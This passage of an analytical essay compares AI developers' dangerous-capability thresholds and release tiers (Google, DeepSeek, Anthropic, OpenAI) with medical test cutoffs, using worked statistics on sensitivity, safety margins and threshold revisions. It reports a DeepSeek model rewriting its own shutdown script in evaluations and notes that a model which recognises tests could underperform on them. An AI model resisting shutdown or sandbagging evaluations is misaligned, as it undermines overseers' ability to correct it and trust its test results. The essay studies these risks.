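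Cybersecurity comes closest to having known cases of dangerous capability, since OpenAI's experts verified that Astra could attack real, hardened software. If Astra, with its safeguards switched off, scored below the alert threshold on another company's early-warning tests, those tests would be inadequate. A score above the threshold would be less informative, because Astra may be well past the dangerous level and the tests could still miss a model that has only just reached it. In biology, nobody could ethically produce an equivalent case by letting a model help with a real attack.

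Google's procedure also risks verification bias, because Google studies a model more closely after it triggers an alert. A developer could reduce this bias by occasionally running the full set of follow-up tests on a model that scored below the alert threshold.

Parts of the safety margin are easier to measure than sensitivity. Developers can use past scores to see how fast their models have been improving. Retesting an old model with the newest methods shows how much better elicitation has added to its score since release, and repeated tests show some of the measurement error. But these measurements don't show whether 70 was the right dangerous level. If the true level is 60, an alert threshold of 59 leaves a margin of only one point, however carefully the developer calculated the original 11.

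### False alarms by design

A low cutoff produces many false alarms, and people learn to ignore alarms that come to nothing. Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts because the nurses were getting too many. Bova and colleagues describe a similar risk among AI developers, who may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, especially near a deadline. Google can move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, which would make such a dismissal easier.

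An alert triggers further testing, not a ban. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly describes developers' thresholds as points at which a model's cyber abilities may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Under the cost rule, the less harm a false positive does, the lower the cutoff should be. The same reasoning underlies Roche's blood test for Alzheimer's, since most of its positive results are wrong but lead only to a referral.

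This reply is mostly convincing, because Google gets a few alerts a year and can investigate each one, while the hospitals in the sepsis study were getting hundreds a day. It is weaker if the follow-up tests are no better than the first ones, or if the company releases the model before they are finished. Alerts could also become routine if every new model triggers one, as may already have happened with Google's cyber alert. Google could respond by adding a second cutoff, closer to the critical level, that triggers a stronger response. That would be safer than raising the first cutoff, because weaker models that cross the first one would still get the extra tests.

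## DeepSeek's release tiers: cutoffs that move with other models

The cutoffs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek described in December 2026 move whenever another company releases a stronger model, whereas Google's alert thresholds change only when Google decides to change them. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it can't undo a release if a cutoff turns out to have been too lenient.

### Three tiers in four risk areas

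On December 3, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of human control over a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that each model gets a separate tier in each area, whatever its overall ranking. A model that trails the leaders on average could still be the most dangerous for cyberattacks.

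A model's release tier depends on how it compares with the strongest open-weight model that people can already download and with a frontier reference set. The reference set consists of the leading models that companies offer only through their own services.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Needed before DeepSeek releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
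| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis, safeguards, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

The five red lines are the fixed part of the policy. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from a Shanghai news site, DeepSeek bases them on a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each one describes a danger by where someone deploys the model, who poses the threat and which abilities make the harm possible. The red lines resemble the capability thresholds that American companies describe in words.

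*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the L2 conditions. DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. Careful filtering of the training data is one such safeguard because it affects every copy of the model, whereas a filter on the company's servers protects only people who use the model there.

For the same reason, DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without its service-level safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a November evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have understated the unprotected model's rate by more than two-thirds. The rate may be higher than 40% in some downloaded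 copies, because users can train the model further.

An L3 model needs a safety margin between its remaining risk and the red line. DeepSeek must record this margin internally, but the policy sets no minimum size for it. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. The model card would give the main findings and the reasons for release, but outsiders might not learn how close the model came to a red line.

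The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including security, law and product, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Inviting outside experts is optional. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, which is a useful protection when so much depends on judgement.

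On December 4, the day after publication, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it used copies that readers had saved. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or only be revising the text. ChinaTechNews described the policy as current on December 5 and didn't mention the removal, so it is unclear whether the document has returned or whether DeepSeek still intends to follow it.

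### Reference groups in medicine

Doctors also use cutoffs that come from a comparison group, as in the blood test for cardiac troponin, a protein that leaks out of injured heart muscle. Under the international definition of a heart attack, a troponin level is a sign of injury if it is above the 99th percentile of a healthy reference group, the level that 99% of healthy people do not exceed. The specificity among such people is therefore 99% by design, but the percentile alone doesn't determine sensitivity. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors also look for a change between repeated tests and for other evidence, such as chest pain or an abnormal heart tracing.

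The cutoff works only if the reference group is healthy. Suppose a hospital recalculated the 99th percentile each month from its own emergency patients, and 5% of them were having heart attacks and had higher troponin than everyone else. Only the top 1% of patients would be above the cutoff, so the test would miss four out of five heart attacks. The more heart attacks there were, the larger the share it would miss. Laboratories avoid this by using a cutoff from a defined group of healthy people. Each troponin test has its own cutoff, often with separate values for men and women.

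Bone density has a different reference group. A scan measures the mineral in a person's bones, and the *T-score* expresses the result as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for healthy young adults. In postmenopausal women and older men, a T-score of −2.5 or lower indicates osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones that makes fractures more likely. At the neck of the thigh bone, the usual reference is a group of white American women aged 20 to 29. On one common make of scanner, their average is 0.858 grams per square centimetre and the standard deviation is 0.120, so the cutoff is

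0.858 − 2.5 × 0.120 = 0.558.

Doctors can also compare a patient with people of her own age, which gives a *Z-score*. This is useful for spotting unusual bone loss, but it would be a poor way to define osteoporosis in older women. If bone densities at each age follow a normal distribution, about 0.6% of women are more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for their age. Osteoporosis would therefore look equally common at 50 and 90, although fractures are far more common at 90. A woman could also lose the diagnosis just by getting older, because she would then be compared with women who have weaker bones.

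Researchers can revise either medical reference group, but they do so openly, as a change to the test, whereas DeepSeek's reference group changes without any decision by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's group also consists of the strongest models available, while the medical groups consist of people who probably don't have the disease.

### The same score in a lower tier

Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 55 on a cyber test, and DeepSeek leaves it unchanged for two months while rivals release stronger models.

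| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference set | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 48 | 54 | 55 | L3 |
| April | 52 | 60 | 55 | L2 |
| May | 58 | 66 | 55 | L1 |

In March, DeepSeek could release the weights of a model that scores 55 only with a documented safety margin. In April, it would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. By May, after a rival has published the weights of a model that scores 58, the ordinary assessment would be enough. If the scores come from the invented model test of earlier sections and one model in ten is dangerous, the chance that DeepSeek's model is dangerous stays at about 23% throughout the three months.

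The model may have been past a red line all along, but in May DeepSeek would no longer have to do the analysis designed to find that out. The ordinary assessment might still reveal the problem, and DeepSeek says it won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Even so, the policy removes the closer check for a reason unrelated to the model.

Small differences between scores also matter more when one model is the cutoff for another. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between 55 and 58 has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. That leaves roughly a 14% chance that DeepSeek's model is actually stronger and belongs in L2.

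Poor elicitation can have the same effect by making DeepSeek's model look weaker than the open-weight one. Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting both models the same way and checking whether a low score reflects refusals instead of a lack of ability. That is harder with the frontier set because DeepSeek can't switch off another company's safeguards. For example, the public version of OpenAI's Astra refused to write exploits at launch, so its score on an exploit test would be too low. This error at least leads to more caution, since a lower frontier score puts more of DeepSeek's models in L3.

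### The argument from added risk

The best reason for a moving cutoff is that a release does harm only if it makes attacks more likely or more severe than they would be without it. If attackers can already download a model that scores 58, withholding one that scores 55 may not stop any of them, but it would deprive researchers and defenders of a model they could run and modify on their own computers.

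This argument is strongest for theft. A framework from METR (2025) requires certain protections for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as an open-weight model on the market. A thief has little reason to steal a model weaker than one anybody can download.

The cost rule gives the same argument in numbers. When one model in ten is dangerous and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff on the invented test is about 46, so a score of 55 is positive. Now suppose that 90% of the harm from releasing a dangerous model would happen anyway, because attackers would use the rival's model instead. A miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, and the cutoff rises to

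50 + 5 × ln(9 × 1/2) ≈ 58.

The score of 55 becomes negative even though the model is no safer than before. A moving cutoff can therefore be rational, provided the estimate that 90% of the harm would happen anyway is about right. That share must be at least 83% for a score of 55 to be negative.

A lower test score doesn't guarantee that. The weaker model might run on cheaper computers, lose its refusals after less retraining, or be better at the one step where an attacker needs help. DeepSeek's separate tiers for the four risk areas partly address this, but "cyberattacks" is still a broad category. A developer that bases its release decision on added risk should estimate what its own model would add, using another model's higher score only as a starting point.

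### Each release can justify the next

An L1 release can't raise the open-weight reference, because the model is weaker than one already available. L2 and L3 releases can raise it, and so can releases by companies with no comparable policy. A single careless company could raise DeepSeek's lower cutoff by a lot, and every developer with the same rule could then release models up to that level with only an ordinary assessment.

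Careful companies can produce a similar result in small steps. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on the invented test, and each new release scores 4 points higher than the one before.

| Release | Score | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 10% |
| First | 54 | 20% |
| Second | 58 | 35% |
| Third | 62 | 55% |
| Fourth | 66 | 73% |
| Fifth | 70 | 86% |

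No release raises the chance by more than about 20 percentage points, so a company that judged only the added risk might approve all five, even though together they raise it from 10% to 86%. The company also can't undo a release, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can contain an open-weight model after its release. Even if the third release proves to be a mistake, the fourth will still be compared with it.

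DeepSeek's policy has two possible defences against this. The red lines could stop the sequence at L2 or L3, although the tiers contain no absolute level. 程 also reports that DeepSeek records how much each release adds to the risk, as well as the cumulative contribution. The cumulative figure can catch a series of small steps, but only if DeepSeek measures it from a fixed starting point. If the starting point moves forward with each release, the cumulative risk will always look small.

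The Frontier Model Forum describes a safer comparison. A new model can count as acceptable because it is less capable than an earlier one, but only if the developer has already judged the earlier model safe without safeguards. A new model of similar ability can also count as acceptable if it will have the same safeguards as the earlier one. DeepSeek's lower cutoff depends instead on the strongest open-weight model, which may not have been shown to be safe.

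### Pinning the comparison to a date

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, also compares a developer's models with other models, but uses models from a stated date. A developer can use the cheaper tests while its models score below, for example, the frontier models of early 2024. The framework leaves the cutoff scores blank for the developer to fill in and lists some results as a guide. On BioLP-Bench, a test about biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20%.

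If a developer set its cutoff at 15%, a rival's release could not change it. A model that reached the cutoff on any of the listed tests would need a more thorough evaluation. If the developer then couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, it would have to add safeguards or halt. The developer could still change the cutoff, but a committee would have to approve the change at least two weeks before it took effect, and the public could see it in a log.

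A date alone can be ambiguous. METR's reference scores include OpenAI's o1, which came out later in 2024, so a developer should name the models and record their scores as well as the date.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology also uses a fixed date, 2021, but Amazon's CBRN threshold becomes harder to reach as public tools improve, even if its wording stays the same.

The drawback of a fixed comparison is that more new models exceed it as models improve. By late 2026, a new model from almost any serious developer would probably exceed the early-2024 level. That is acceptable if exceeding it only leads to further testing, but permanently banning the release of such models would do little good if attackers could already download better ones.

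DeepSeek could use both kinds of comparison by fixing the reference models for its tiers and considering newer rivals in the red-line analysis. If it fixed the references in March, the model in the example would remain L3 in April and May. In May, DeepSeek could still argue to its ethics committee that releasing the model would add little risk, but it would also have to show that the model was safely below the red line.

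## AI research automation: thresholds rewritten as models approach them

DeepSeek's cutoffs move automatically when rivals release stronger models. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote two of its capability thresholds in 2026, while its newest models were close to them. One covers AI that speeds up AI research, and the other covers new biological and chemical weapons. A company may rewrite a threshold because it has learned something about the danger or because the old wording would have forced it to act, and outsiders can struggle to tell which.

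Automating AI research is a worry because it could create a feedback loop. A model that speeds up research helps its developer build a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up research further. Abilities could then improve faster than companies and governments can prepare for them.

### From "dramatically accelerate" to twice as fast

*Autonomy Threat Models* summarizes Anthropic's policy as of version 3.1, when the company was concerned about AI that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on sets of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

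METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence established this. The survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR objected more broadly that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

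Staff surveys may also overstate how much AI speeds up work. The forum thread *wunan's shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of a model estimated their own speedup at a median of 2 times. One participant didn't believe the figure, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The research tasks were becoming less useful too. The Next Web reported that by August the models had saturated Anthropic's clearest evaluations. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

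Anthropic also had its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the spring it fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored only 1 point above it. A developer could therefore conclude that progress had sped up or that the trend had continued, depending on which model it looked at.

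Anthropic changed its policy again in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new threshold's two conditions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the revision among the policy changes since the previous report, along with a change to the threshold for novel weapons.

| Threshold | Earlier wording, paraphrased | New wording, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
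| AI research | AI can fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate it | Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is a plausible cause |
| Novel weapons | AI can significantly help the relevant attackers | AI can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise |

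Anthropic called the weapons change a clarification. For AI research, a measured rate of progress has obvious advantages over saturated tasks and a small survey. It also partly addresses METR's objection, since the rate could double long before AI replaces the researchers.

Under the new research threshold, counting expected progress and requiring only a "plausible" link to AI both make a positive result more likely, but comparing with the fastest sustained rate of the past, instead of the average, makes one less likely. The weapons change shifts the threshold in only one direction, because a model can help an attacker significantly without replacing an expert.

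### What has to double

Doubling overall progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its investigation of Anthropic, explains that better models come from both more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because computing power is growing no faster than before.

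Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from better methods. To double the total, progress on methods must speed up by a factor of

1 + 1/*s*.

That is 3 if methods supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speedup AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, so that progress on methods grows with the square root of each, making that progress 2 to 3 times faster requires the researchers' work to speed up 4 to 9 times. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that their work has to speed up about 10 times.

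By the same calculation, if AI doubles researchers' speed, progress on methods rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. Models would therefore have reached a threshold of "researchers work twice as fast" far earlier than the one Anthropic adopted. These multiples depend heavily on the choice of a square root. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would shrink to about 2.7 to 4.8.

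This is a reason to be careful with the word "doubling" in a safety policy. Overall progress is the better quantity to watch if the danger is that models improve too fast for anyone to prepare. However, changes in it take time to appear, because a model has to be in use for a while before it affects its successors.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in a private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

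In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. The August report therefore understated the acceleration, even though its description of the factor as "less than two" was consistent with its central estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

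METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

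Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares that judgement with the benchmark estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
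| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main analysis gives the narrowest range, but its interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

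The shape of the curve is also disputed. A single large jump by one model could make a straight line through the later scores look steeper, even if progress soon returned to its old pace. METR thought a lasting change was more likely once it included the newer unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redrew the graph, found that a jump at the Mythos models followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. On that reading, Anthropic had accelerated a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace.

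The difference in baselines adds more doubt. METR compared recent progress with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration becomes about 1.6-fold.

If the baseline is right and the main analysis is the only evidence, the interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Under the rule from the discussion of prostate cancer, treating the result as positive is then worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A lower ratio would be hard to defend for an early warning about runaway progress. The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore matters only if a company uses it to decide whether to write "not yet".

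METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

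### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected those conclusions.

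Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is sensible for a method that rivals could copy, because if the danger is a race, publishing ways to speed it up would make it worse. The reason is harder to accept for a summary figure that reveals no method.

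METR's access makes its conclusion much more credible than a company's own statement, but others still can't repeat the analysis. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two details also matter for METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

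An outsider who applied Anthropic's rule correctly to public data could have reached the wrong answer, because that data left out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was one jump and no lasting change. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

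### A threshold met by forecast

In early November, Anthropic warned investors in a filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that the threshold was met, but it based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

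Under the July wording, that is enough for a positive result. Acting on a forecast makes sense because by the time the measured pace has clearly doubled, the models responsible have been in use for months. Google sets its alert thresholds below the critical level for the same reason. There was also reason to expect the pace to keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

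The same wording makes the August result harder to understand. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and its models kept getting more useful to its researchers, so it might have been expected to forecast a factor of two before long. It had reason to be cautious about forecasting that, since it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But between August and November, its forecast must have changed along with its measurements. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic expected in August, and how far ahead it was looking, to judge whether it was late.

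A forecast is also easier to revise than an observation. If the next model disappoints, Anthropic could say that it no longer expects a doubling and withdraw the positive result. That would be fair if it had written down the forecast and the date by which it should come true. Otherwise, the word "expect" could let the company declare the threshold met almost whenever it wanted, or never.

### One sibling above the line, one below

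OpenAI rates individual models for AI self-improvement, whereas Anthropic's rule concerns the pace of the whole company. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's research, compared with 2024, as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI reported at launch that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached this threshold.

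On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not. Their other ratings are identical, at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement.

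OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of evaluations for this threshold. But ratings on either side of the threshold don't show how far apart two models are. Astra and Sol could differ greatly, or Astra could be just above the threshold and Sol just below it. To tell which is true, a reader has to compare both scores with the cutoff and the measurement error.

In a hypothetical test with 100 research tasks and a cutoff of 60%, one model solves 62 tasks and another from the same family solves 55. Each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, because another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. So there is about a 34% chance that the higher-scoring model's true success rate is below 60%, and about a 16% chance that the lower-scoring model's is above it. The gap between the scores is 7 points, about the same as its standard error.

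| Number of tasks | Score that puts a model clearly above 60% | Score that puts a model clearly below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 52% |
| 400 | 64% | 56% |
| 1,600 | 62% | 58% |

"Clearly" here means with 95% confidence. On 100 tasks, the sibling models would have to score about 16 points apart, with the cutoff midway between them, before a reader could trust both ratings. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison between them more precise but does less to show which side of a fixed cutoff each is on.

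Even a real gap can be small in practice. Using METR's graph of Anthropic's models, dprkay calculated that a difference of 1.6 or 1.7 points on the index equaled three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. If OpenAI were improving at a similar rate, a sibling model five points behind would catch up in about two months, so a negative rating for that model would be useful only briefly.

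Adding more tasks also can't correct the score of a model that recognises a test and underperforms. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the first Astra, which was already good at it. This matters less for Astra's rating, which was positive, than it would for a negative rating of a similar model.

OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models, so a mistake about Sol would probably do less harm than it would under ordinary ones. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached the threshold but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. The rating is therefore more useful as a warning than as proof that OpenAI has the danger under control.

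### Recalibration or a moved goalpost?

A developer sometimes has good reason to change a threshold or cutoff. For instance, when the PSA cutoff was lowered to match a new measuring scale, the same men still tested positive. A revision is suspicious when it changes which cases count as positive even though neither the scale nor what people know about the harm has changed.

Readers can check this with four questions:

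- Did the developer make the change before it knew the result?
- Does the change rest on new evidence about harm?
- Did the developer score older models under the new rule?
- Would the old rule have given a different answer?

Timing counts against both of Anthropic's revisions. The new weapons wording appeared less than two weeks before the system card for Mythos 5, a model Anthropic then placed just below the threshold. The new research wording took effect in July, and the August report assessed models from the middle of that month. Anthropic had already spent months measuring its models' progress. But the timing doesn't prove bad faith. Companies often discover that a threshold is vague only when a model gets close to it, because until then nobody has to decide what "significantly" or "dramatically" means.

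Evidence about harm can justify revising a threshold even when a model is close to reaching it. If a laboratory trial showed that a model's advice never helps a well-resourced team unless the model replaces a specialist, raising the weapons threshold to "functionally substitute" would be right, whatever the latest model could do. But calling the change a clarification isn't evidence about harm. The revision to the AI research threshold has a better justification, since METR had explained months earlier how accelerating AI research could become dangerous before the work was fully automated.

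Rescoring older models shows the effect of the new rule. This is fairly easy for the AI research threshold because the index covers past models, so anyone with the data can check whether and when the pace of progress doubled. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum post on the August report, notes that Anthropic's analysis showed progress speeding up, but not yet to double the earlier pace. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic would have to judge the same models under both wordings. If several older models change from positive to negative, it would be reasonable to ask what makes them safer than the company used to think.

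According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August, as it had with Mythos 5 in June, that its models may give attackers significant uplift. Under the earlier wording of the weapons threshold, that would probably have been a positive result. Because there is no new evidence that this kind of help is harmless, the change looks more like a loosening of the threshold than a recalibration.

The best defence of rewriting the threshold is that "significantly help" had become too broad to be useful. If every new model meets a threshold, the company can't use it to identify which ones need extra protection. That is a good reason to add a higher threshold but a weak reason to remove the lower one, which could still trigger its original safeguards.

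For AI research, the old rule gives no clear answer because it doesn't define "dramatically" with a number. The new wording led to a positive result within about four months, so it probably wasn't written to avoid one. On the evidence METR published, the bigger problem was how Anthropic described its August estimate, which was 1.97 against a cutoff of 2, as "not yet". If a company can describe such a close result this way, it can avoid a positive result without moving the cutoff.

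The damage from repeated small revisions can add up, even when each one seems minor. Suppose that, on the invented test with a cutoff of 50, the developer finds reasons to count half of the models scoring between 50 and 55 as negative. Among 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, the test now misses 23 dangerous models instead of 16 and flags 101 harmless ones instead of 143. A fixed cutoff of about 52.7 would miss the same 23 but flag only 91 harmless ones, so the developer would have done better to raise the cutoff openly than to make exceptions after seeing the scores.

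A developer that discovers a flaw in its threshold at the last minute can avoid most of this problem. It can apply the old rule to the model it is testing, use the new one from the next model onwards, and publish the results under both rules for the models in between. If the old rule is too flawed to use even once more, someone other than the team that wants to release the model should decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but had not done so by the time of the August report.

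## What a written record of a cutoff should contain

To judge a revised threshold, readers need to know the old rule and when and why the developer adopted it. Medical researchers have a standard checklist for reporting this kind of information about a test. AI developers have nothing as specific, although laws and codes have begun to call for parts of it.

### Medicine's checklist

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should report. Under one item, researchers should define the cutoff, give their reasons for it, and say whether they fixed it in advance or chose it after looking at the data. Under another, they should report the same for the reference standard. For Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, following these items would have meant publishing the calculation behind the figure of 2.8.

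Several other items would apply to an AI test with little change. Researchers should say what the test is for, how they handled inconclusive results, how precise their estimates are, how they chose the sample size, and who paid for the study.

Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. After the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items than before. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles in a radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained how the researchers handled inconclusive results. Only one article gave a registration number, which lets readers check that the plan came before the results.

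The list also omits how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* proposes eight more items to help economists work out whether a test is worth its cost. An AI developer's record would need to include the relative harm of the two errors from the start, because the cost rule can't produce a cutoff without it.

### Cutoffs that fit one sample too well

Suppose a developer gives the invented model test to ten models whose true abilities it already knows. The harmless ones score 29, 37, 41, 46 and 47, and the dangerous ones score 49, 54, 61, 66 and 70. A cutoff of 48 separates the two groups perfectly, so the developer might report a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. But dangerous models in general average 60 on this test and harmless ones average 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. On future models, a cutoff of 48 would have a sensitivity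 of 88% and a specificity of 79%. It would do worse on them because the developer fitted it to a gap that appeared by chance in the first ten scores.

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) used simulated studies to measure how much a test's accuracy is overstated when the same data are used to choose the cutoff and estimate the accuracy. Each study used the cutoff with the highest Youden's index. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies with 40 participants and 86% in studies with 200. A reader of one of the small studies would expect the test to miss about 10 of every 100 cases, but it would miss 16.

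The same thing happens with real patients. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) pooled the answers of 44,503 people to a short depression questionnaire. A cutoff of 8 had the highest Youden's index in the full data. The paper then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and treated each sample as a separate study.

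| People in each study | Average error in sensitivity, best cutoff for that study | Average error in sensitivity, cutoff of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The error almost disappears, even in small studies, when the cutoff is fixed in advance. When the cutoff was chosen separately in each study, it also varied, from 2 to 21 in studies of 100 people and from 5 to 11 in studies of 1,000. Specificity stayed within about one point of its true value, because 90% of the participants didn't have depression and even a small study included plenty of them. A study of 100 had only about ten people with depression, which is still more than the number of dangerous models a developer could hope to test.

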